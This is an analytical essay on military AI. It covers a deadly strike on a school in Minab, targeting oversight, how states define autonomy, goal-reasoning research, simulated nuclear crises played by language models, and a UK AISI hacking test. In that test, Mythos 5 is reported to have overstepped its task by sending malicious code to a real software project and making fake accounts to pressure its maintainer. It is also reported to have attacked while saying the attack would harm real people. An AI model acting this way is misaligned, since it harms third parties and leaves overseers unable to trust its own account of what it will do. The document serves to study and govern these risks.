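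The US Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used those records to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on a preliminary military investigation told The New York Times (2026). The officers reportedly didn't check the records against current pictures or intelligence.

Later reports suggest that the military had information that could have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems didn't exchange information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If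 both accounts are right, better connections between databases would have addressed only part of the problem.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. The reported facts support this. Looking at a recent picture of the building is about the easiest precaution available, and because the building couldn't move, taking time to look wouldn't have risked losing the target.

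### What AI had to do with it

Nobody has publicly established whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or had any part in the strike. Central Command used AI in the war, and some accounts of the strike conclude too quickly from this that AI chose the school.

Some commentary also clears the software too quickly. Developments Today reports that Maven retrieved the old record without any warning that the site had changed, and blames the stale data rather than Maven's algorithms. It cites an official investigation briefed to congressional committees, but in July lawmakers were still complaining that they had not seen the investigation's reports. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* likewise considers AI an unlikely cause and says that people validated the strike with satellite pictures. That is hard to reconcile with reports that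 officers relied on outdated records without checking current images.

Even if the model worked as designed, the system around it may have been badly designed. A target database is reference data, so retraining the model wouldn't correct it. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a list change from military to civilian use each year. After ten years without checks, about 9.6 percent of the entries (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would be wrong, or 96 on a list of 1,000 buildings. Checking every entry each year would keep the number to about 10, and checking each one again before an attack could catch most of those.

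Software could enforce that last check by blocking any target whose record is more than, say, 90 days old. It could also compare old and new images and flag changes such as the fence, the entrances and the sports field at Minab. These checks are a reason to use more AI in targeting, but according to CNN's sources, senior officers ignored warnings that people had already given. A software warning would have helped only if it had blocked the strike or someone had acted on it.

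Armies made this kind of mistake before they had language models. In 1999 US forces, relying on faulty intelligence, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. TRT World quotes George Tenet, then the CIA's director, telling Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". AI adds a difficulty because it lets a military use far more of its old records in a day. If staff can process five times as many targets but check no more records than before, a larger share of the list will go unchecked.

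### The investigations

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the military's internal inquiry pointed to US responsibility within a week. An independent investigation also began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to conduct the investigation, but has not named the officer. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week.

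In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The findings don't appear to have become public by early December.

The delay has practical consequences. If the fault lay in how Maven displays old records, other commands using Maven could be making the same mistake. The United States may have to keep some details of how it gathers intelligence secret, but it could probably publish the age of the record and the steps staff skipped without revealing much to Iran.

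### The September hearing and the House bill

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives examined these questions at a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, so none was currently running a targeting staff.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. She gave Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes.

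These three shortages need different remedies. More reviewers would provide time, and access to the original pictures and other databases would provide information. The ability to challenge a recommendation depends partly on rank. A junior analyst may have excellent evidence that a building is a school and still be unable to stop a strike that a general wants, unless the rules let the analyst put it on hold.

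Congress has considered regulating the software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon set guidelines for AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The bill lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack. This would subject programs like Maven to the kind of governance that Directive 3000.09 now applies to weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" in comments to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

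Clark considers the issue difficult, partly because a conventional planning staff has built-in checks. An intelligence analyst, a weapons specialist and a pilot notice different problems in the same plan. If one model does all three jobs, errors it makes in one may not be caught in the others, and its reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours oversight by Congress but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

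The wording covers only systems *intended* to influence decisions about force. If staff start using a general-purpose chatbot, bought for drafting emails, to rank targets, a lawyer could argue that the chatbot isn't covered because nobody intended it for that. A rule based on actual use would avoid this problem.

The two chambers hadn't agreed on a final defence bill by 9 December, so the committee's proposal isn't law. The Pentagon could extend its directive to targeting software without waiting for Congress.

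### Britain and Australia

Britain's standard, which The Cove summarises as "appropriate human oversight", is as flexible as the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main difference is that the British policy, JSP 936, also covers programs that only recommend targets, while the American policy, Directive 3000.09, usually doesn't.

Australia issued a policy on military AI in March 2026, but it sets no operational standard for how much human judgement an attack needs. An article in The Cove offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine covers the issue. Such procedures can be more useful than wording in a national policy, because they can specify who checks a target and what that person must record. But a unit can drop its own procedure when the pace of operations increases, so commanders would need to make it binding.

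Both countries, unlike the United States, belong to Additional Protocol I. When they ratified it, both declared that commanders have to judge an attack based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The analyst's note about Minab would be a hard case, because a commander could argue that a note in a separate computer system wasn't reasonably available. But an army that can connect 179 data feeds to find targets can probably also be expected to connect the ones that identify schools.

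Differences between national rules could matter in a coalition. If an Australian officer in a combined headquarters reviews a target that an American system recommended, the two countries' rules may require different evidence. The officer remains bound by Australia's treaty obligations, so Australia would need access to the data behind the recommendation.

### Does AI give people more time to think?

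One hope is that software will take over the tedious work and leave people free to judge. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. She also wants people to remain accountable.

Suppose an analyst works a 10-hour shift. Each target takes 50 minutes to research and 10 minutes to judge, so the analyst completes 10 targets. An AI system then cuts the research to 5 minutes. The analyst's commander can use the time saved in different ways:

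| What the commander asks for | Targets per shift | Minutes to judge each |
|---|---|---|
| The old method, without AI | 10 | 10 |
| The same number of targets, with AI | 10 | 55 |
| Four times as many | 40 | 10 |
| Ten times as many | 100 | 1 |

The same software can therefore produce either result, depending on the commander's demand for targets. A commander can also keep the number of targets the same and cut the staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite an Army corps that used Maven to do with about 20 people what had once taken 2,000. They believe AI could make other military processes faster, with fewer people, while maintaining human judgement. That is possible, but any time saved by the software that goes into working faster or cutting staff is not available for judging targets more carefully.

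Faster planning has one clear benefit for civilians, which is that planners can use more recent information. The United States traditionally plans its daily air attacks over 72 hours, and in that time a family can move into a house that was empty when planning began. A shorter cycle would have made no difference at Minab, where the record was about ten years out of date, unless the planners had used some of the time saved to get a new picture.

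The pessimistic claim is that human approval has become a formality. Research on automation bias gives it some support, as does the account of an Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system marked. But quick approval isn't always careless, since a commander who has studied an airfield for months may need only a few seconds to approve an attack on it. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) notes that the human and organisational side of modern targeting has received far less attention than the technology, which helps explain why there is so little good evidence for either claim.

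### Records that could settle it

The approval rate, an obvious measure of human judgement in targeting, can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. One group of reviewers rejects 50 at random and on average catches two or three of the wrong ones. A second group also rejects 50 but catches 40 of the wrong ones. Both groups approve 95 percent of the recommendations, although the first group exercises no judgement.

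The useful measure of human review is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. An army could measure it by occasionally inserting false targets, such as an old military building that is now a clinic, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught all of 60 false targets, the army could be fairly confident that they miss no more than about 5 percent of errors of that kind. It would have to lock these entries so that nobody could assign a weapon to them. It would also have to keep reviewers from telling the false targets from real recommendations, or they would be careful only with the tests.

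Ordinary logs could reveal how people reached their decisions. For each target, the system should record:

- The date when someone last verified what the building is used for.
- Which pictures and reports each reviewer opened, and for how long.
- Any warning or disagreement, and who overruled it.
- The reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Eli Talbert's proposal, described by Wondrasek, is to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and to require a one-sentence reason. If the records show that analysts almost always switch to the AI's answer, including when it is wrong, their approval is close to a formality. The proposal would slow analysts down a little, but writing a sentence takes less time than researching most targets. A busy analyst might paste in the same sentence every time, but that would also be visible in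 the records.

The army then has to compare these records with what its weapons hit. A proposal in Responsible Statecraft would give independent investigators binding access to evidence, following the model of the international rules for aircraft accidents. Investigators with security clearances could see secret records without publishing them. The Arms Control Association describes a narrower measure in the Senate's draft defence bill, which would require records for autonomous weapons, but the people reviewing a list at headquarters need a record just as much.

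With such records, the Minab investigators could find out whether an AI system had recommended the school, what it had displayed, and whether anyone had looked at a current picture. If a reviewer had studied one for ten minutes and still missed the sports field, the military would need to improve its reviewers' training or its pictures. If nobody had opened one, adding another approval would probably not help unless the new reviewer had to look at a recent picture first.

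## Whether systems may set their own objectives

The officers who produced the coordinates for the school in Minab were working towards an objective that people had set, whether or not software helped them. A more capable system might also choose the objective. People who argue about whether to allow this often mean different things by "setting its own objectives", which can describe a drone that chooses to fly around a hill or one that attacks a target nobody specified.

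### Five powers

The table lists five powers an army could give its tank-hunting drone, ordered from the one that takes the least control away from the commander to the one that takes the most.

| Power | Example | Does it exist? | Does any state permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Flying round a hill to avoid a radar | Yes, in many fielded weapons | Yes, widely |
| Choosing among targets in a class that people defined | Picking one of six tanks | Yes, in the Harpy and reportedly the V2U | Yes, including the United States, usually after senior review |
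| Forming a subgoal | Destroying a jammer first because it is blocking the search | Yes, in tests | Few rules mention it |
| Changing the mission objective | Leaving the tanks to defend a convoy | Yes, in tests, under rules that people wrote | No state is known to permit it for attacks |
| Changing the rules of engagement | Deciding that lorries are now targets | Not in any publicly known system | No state is known to permit it |

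Just Security takes the Pentagon's directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive weapon that selects its own targets. That seems too strong, since the directive explains how to get one approved. Just Security's better evidence is that it found no reports of the United States deploying such a weapon. It does mention projects that could eventually produce one, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

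Whether a task is a subgoal or a new mission depends on how the commander words the order. If the order is to destroy the tanks in a valley, a drone that leaves them to defend a convoy has changed its mission. If the order is to keep the convoy safe, destroying the tanks and defending the convoy are both subgoals, and the drone can switch between them without changing its mission. A commander who gives a broad order may therefore unintentionally let the drone choose its mission.

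Rules of engagement are the orders that govern when, and against what, troops may use force. A drone could in effect change these rules by lowering its own confidence threshold for attacking, even if no one described it that way. If it lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 because it was running short of targets, it would attack vehicles that its commander had told it to leave alone.

### How goal reasoning works

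Goal reasoning is a branch of AI in which software detects surprises and then chooses or changes its own goals. Much of the military research comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes two conditions that make it useful: the operator can't always be reached, as with underwater vehicles that may be out of contact for weeks, and nobody can write down the right goal for every situation in advance. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a ship's situation would have 2²⁰ combinations, or slightly more than a million.

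The laboratory's best-known early program was ARTUE, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, tested in a simulator that the Navy used for training. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarise one of its scenarios, in which a Navy ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks. The program's reasoning would run roughly like this, with invented numbers in the last step:

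1. **Predict.** The planner chooses a course past each unidentified vessel and lists what should be true after every action, including that the ship is undamaged.
2. **Notice a discrepancy.** The ship is damaged, which doesn't match the prediction.
3. **Explain it.** No visible vessel could have caused the damage, so the program assumes that there is a hidden submarine.
4. **Form a goal.** A rule written by experts links an attack by a hidden submarine to the goal of finding and destroying it.
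5. **Rank the goals.** Experts have given each goal a level of importance. If destroying the submarine has an 8 and identifying vessels has a 3, the planner starts hunting the submarine.

The ship was ordered to identify vessels and ended up trying to destroy one without a new order. But people had written the rule and the ranking, so the program had less freedom than the phrase "chooses its own goals" suggests. The step most likely to go wrong is explaining the damage. If a drifting mine had caused it, the ship would still go looking for a submarine, and it might find one that had nothing to do with the explosion.

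### What the experiments measured

Molineaux and colleagues reported that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed to the result. McKenney and Ruml consider this weak evidence that a separate goal-choosing component is necessary. They point out that an engine stops if someone removes its carburettor, but that fuel injection might still work better.

In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) replaced the expert-written rules with learning. When the new program was unsure which goal to pursue, it asked an expert, played by a second program, which could also criticise its choices after each trial. The learner reached 90 percent of the original ARTUE's performance after 5 trials of a submarine hunt and 15 trials of a scenario with a storm, an iceberg and a sinking ship.

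The system took longer to learn when the expert overlooked some of its mistakes. Without any criticism, it could fail catastrophically, because its own questions never exposed a wrong assumption it had made early on. The available goals were the same throughout. A system can therefore have a sensible set of goals and still learn to pursue them at the wrong times.

The laboratory later tested a goal-reasoning program on a real underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, in work that Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) call preliminary. In the tests Aha describes, the vehicle encountered a simulated surface vessel while surveying an area, as it might when looking for mines. If it detected only engine noise, it continued the survey. If it detected active sonar, it inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for it, retreated to a safe point and resumed the survey once the sonar stopped.

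The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all 6 trials in the water. Only three of the water trials involved a hostile vessel, and three successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The water was also calm, and the engine noise and sonar were simulated. The trials show that a small onboard computer can do this kind of reasoning, but they provide little evidence of how reliably it would do so in a war.

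The laboratory's air-combat program, the Tactical Battle Manager, controlled simulated uncrewed aircraft in long-range fights. It changed its goal when a human pilot ordered it to, when its plan was failing or when it found a better target. Across 200 fights between teams of four, it won 165 and lost 5 against a program designed with help from former fighter pilots. Against a simplified version of itself, it won 127 and lost 50. The second result is probably the better guide to what its reasoning added, because the first opponent differed from it in many other ways.

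Fighter pilots who led one to three of these aircraft in a simulator reported that the aircraft reduced their workload. A team won by destroying all the enemy aircraft, so the results don't show whether a commander would have agreed with each change of goal.

### A system with only one goal

McKenney and Ruml argue that a system doesn't need a list of goals to behave as if it were switching between them. In their simulation, a Navy ship defends cargo ships from hidden submarines. Its only goal is to minimise a total cost:

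| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Navy ship moves one space | 1 |
| A submarine damages the Navy ship | 10 |
| A submarine damages a cargo ship | 20 |
| A submarine destroys the Navy ship | 40 |
| A submarine destroys a cargo ship | 80 |

At each turn, the program generates 30 possible arrangements of the submarines, plans five moves ahead in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. Across 200 random maps, it did better than every alternative except a planner that could see all the submarines. It started patrolling, although nobody had programmed it to. In one example it stayed still because it estimated that there were no submarines, then changed its behaviour when two cargo ships came under attack.

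The ship would comply with a ban on changing goals because its goal never changes, yet its behaviour changes as much as ARTUE's did. People instead control it through the costs, which make a cargo ship worth two Navy ships, so the program should sacrifice its own ship to save a cargo ship if there is only one move left. That might be right for an uncrewed escort. If 200 sailors were aboard, a commander would have to make that decision, and people could easily overlook it in a cost table.

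### Agents built on language models

Experts had to write ARTUE's rules by hand. A language model can propose goals without such rules, which makes it more adaptable but leaves lawyers and testers much less to review. Civilian researchers are already trying this on underwater robots. In *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy*, Buchholz, Carlucho and colleagues (2025) divide the work of a vehicle among several language-model agents, which interpret its surroundings and plan its missions as conditions change.

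Military interest, including the agent project in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, is mostly in planning software at headquarters. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare". According to Just Security, this involves agents that plan, test and execute multi-step actions and offer commanders possible courses of action. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

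If an agent only proposes plans, a person can reject a bad subgoal before the agent acts on it. This gets harder as the agent carries out more steps itself, because many subgoals will exist only in its working notes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that unexpected interactions inside battle-management software could corrupt its agents' goals, leading to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

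Marketing overstates how autonomous current weapons are. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route without satellite navigation, find the target and choose how to strike it. Russia's V2U has come closest.

### How states draw the line

France has probably set the clearest limits. In April 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee rejected weapons that could act without a human commander assessing the situation and could change their own operating rules, particularly those on attacking targets, beyond the framework people had set. It accepted weapons that perform tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within limits set by a commander who remains responsible. Under this approach, a drone sent to attack tanks could choose one of six but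 couldn't add lorries to its list of targets.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, and it kills regardless of the circumstances or target. It also evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what people expect.

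Including evolution among the five characteristics addresses a real problem, because a weapon that keeps learning can acquire goals that no reviewer has examined. But hardly any weapon meets a definition that requires all five. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside it, even if the weapon rewrote its own target list. In 2022 China proposed treating weapons with these characteristics as unacceptable and regulating other autonomous weapons, so the ban would still cover only weapons that meet the narrow definition.

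Britain's definition of an autonomous system used to be even more demanding. Its military doctrine said such a system could understand higher-level intent and direction, then choose its own actions to achieve the desired result. No existing machine clearly met this definition, so the government could say that it had no plans for autonomous weapons while developing systems that other countries would have called autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those used by other governments. Britain has since stopped relying on it, and the government told Parliament in 2024 that it wouldn't adopt an official definition. Its policy now depends on context-appropriate human involvement.

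The UN experts' report of September 2026 distinguishes systems by whether they choose targets without a human operator, not by whether they change their goals. Existing weapons can meet this criterion, so it avoids the main weakness of the Chinese and former British definitions. But it doesn't separate a drone that picks one of six tanks from one that decides to hunt lorries, so France's complaint that the report sets no limits on a system changing its own mission parameters deserves attention.

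The United States has no specific rule on this either. The White House memorandum's steerability requirement comes closest, since a system would seem to fail it by replacing its mission objective without human approval.

### The case for letting systems change their goals

The usual argument for letting systems set their own objectives is that they can lose communications. An underwater survey vehicle that detects a hostile ship can't ask for instructions, and if it has only its original goal, it will keep surveying until the ship finds it. In air combat, the reason is speed, because an enemy missile can make a plan useless within seconds. Engineers can prepare responses to the surprises they anticipate, but others will happen.

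A fixed goal can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose drones sent to destroy tanks lose their communication link, and the tank crews surrender five minutes later. The drones will keep attacking unless they can recognise the surrender and abandon the mission. Recognising surrender is hard, but a ban on systems changing their own goals would rule out some changes, like this one, that almost everybody would want.

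Supporters also compare the system to a subordinate. Many armies teach officers to tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and to let them choose the method. If the situation changes, a good lieutenant departs from the literal order to achieve what the commander wanted. For example, a lieutenant sent to capture a bridge so that supplies can cross looks for another crossing if the enemy blows up the bridge. Commanders accept the risk that a lieutenant will misjudge such a situation, and supporters argue that they could accept the same risk from a machine that misjudged no more often.

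### Where the comparison with a subordinate fails

A commander trusts a lieutenant partly because they have had similar training and the lieutenant knows without being told that the commander doesn't want a hospital destroyed to clear a road. A machine has only the rules, penalties or examples that people gave it. Cases of specification gaming show that it can easily satisfy those while defeating their purpose, and letting it choose new goals gives it more ways to do so.

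A commander can also question a lieutenant. Before an operation, subordinates often explain their plan back to the commander, which reveals misunderstandings while there is still time to correct them. Afterwards, an investigator can ask the lieutenant why the plan was changed. If the answer is bad enough, a court can punish the lieutenant, and the possibility of punishment gives other lieutenants a reason to be careful. Engineers can retrain or scrap a machine, but this gives other machines no reason to be careful.

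When a system sets its own objectives, it can be unclear who is responsible for what it does. Zampaglione and colleagues warn of an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility no longer fall on the same person. Suppose a drone ordered to hunt tanks decides by itself to attack a road convoy. The commander didn't order that attack, the engineer may never have heard of the convoy, and the official approved the drone for use against tanks. Under international law, the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do. But individual criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and if nobody foresaw the drone's goal, there may be no one who meets that standard.

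An army could reply that the commander is responsible for launching a system that could choose its own goals. That is fair if the commander knew which goals were possible. If nobody knew, holding the commander responsible would punish them for something no amount of care could have prevented, or it would stop commanders from using such systems at all.

Legal reviewers face the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether a weapon can distinguish its targets from civilians without knowing what its targets will be. The objection is much weaker for goals that don't involve force. For example, a lawyer can approve "retreat if a ship appears hostile" without knowing which ship will appear.

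### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

There is some evidence on how language models rank competing goals when nobody has ranked them in advance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since succeeded all three.

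On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, without telling the opponent.

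In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

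GPT-5.2's response to deadlines matters most for the question of objectives. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won six of eight when there was one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games would be about 3 percent. With a deadline, the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out war.

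Payne thinks training had given GPT-5.2 a preference for avoiding escalation, which could outweigh winning until a deadline meant that restraint would mean losing. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, testers could see a model rank its goals sensibly in many exercises without time pressure and still not know how it would rank them shortly before a deadline, which military orders often include.

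The games are weak evidence about a real crisis. The states were fictional, the models were playing to win, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A person playing a board game might also use nuclear weapons freely. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference between games with and without them. No humans played the same games for comparison, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

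### Harmful steps nobody assigned

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave AI agents a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, 19 actions in all. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model took part in 43 of the 122 runs and was responsible in nine of the 10.

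The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate of nine runs in 43 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

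Mythos 5 kept its mission objective of retrieving the data and adopted the attack on the software project as a step towards it. A rule that only stopped systems from changing their missions would have allowed everything Mythos 5 did.

The test is also relevant to the comparison with a subordinate. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behavior in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

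These models' answers were often not a good guide to what they would do, whereas a commander who asks a lieutenant to explain a plan assumes that the answer is. An officer could ask a planning agent whether it would be wrong to target a civilian network, get the right answer, and still learn little about whether the agent would target one that blocked its objective.

### Choosing only from approved goals

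A middle course is to let a system choose its own goals, but only from a list that people have approved. The Navy's underwater vehicle worked this way. Lawyers can review the list, testers can try the system on each goal, and a commander can know in advance every goal it might pursue.

Reviewing the goals one by one isn't enough, because their order matters. "Identify the vessel" followed by "attack the submarine" is very different from the reverse. Ten approved goals allow 720 sequences of three different goals (10 × 9 × 8). Engineers can rule out some of these sequences with precedence constraints, which require one goal to come before another. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop* adds such constraints to a program that selects goals for several underwater vehicles.

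A system can still form a harmful subgoal while pursuing an approved goal. Suppose an uncrewed escort may choose only among protecting cargo ships, searching for submarines and retreating. It plans with McKenney and Ruml's costs, which assign no cost to harming any other vessel. A submarine is about to damage a cargo ship, at a cost of 20. The planner finds that the escort can force a fishing boat into the submarine's line of fire by moving three spaces, at a cost of 3. Because 3 is less than 20, the escort uses the fishing crew as a shield.

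Using civilians as a shield is illegal, but "protect cargo ships" is a lawful goal, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it. The engineers could add a penalty for endangering fishing boats. But they would also have to think of lifeboats, ferries and divers, and a large enough military gain could still outweigh whatever penalty they chose.

Restricting the actions a system can take is more dependable than restricting its goals. Separate software could forbid an autonomous escort from approaching civilian vessels, whatever its current goal, provided the escort's sensors can recognise them. A drone that can only fly, look and attack tanks has few ways to form a harmful subgoal. A language-model agent with internet access has many, because the permission it needs to look up a map may also let it open an account or send code to a stranger. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on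 by default in its hacking tests. Without that access, a model could not take most such steps even if it tried.

Armies could also treat changes of goal differently depending on whether they lead to more force or less. A system might be free to break off, retreat or ask for instructions, but need a person's approval to attack a new kind of target or attack in support of a new mission. This would keep most of the benefit in the surrender and underwater vehicle examples.

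As with other fallbacks, an enemy could deliberately trigger a retreat, in this case by using a cheap device that imitates active sonar. Losing a few hours of mapping may be acceptable for the underwater vehicle. But if an escort retreats from the same device, it leaves the cargo ships undefended. A commander therefore needs to decide before the mission starts whether to permit even a retreat.
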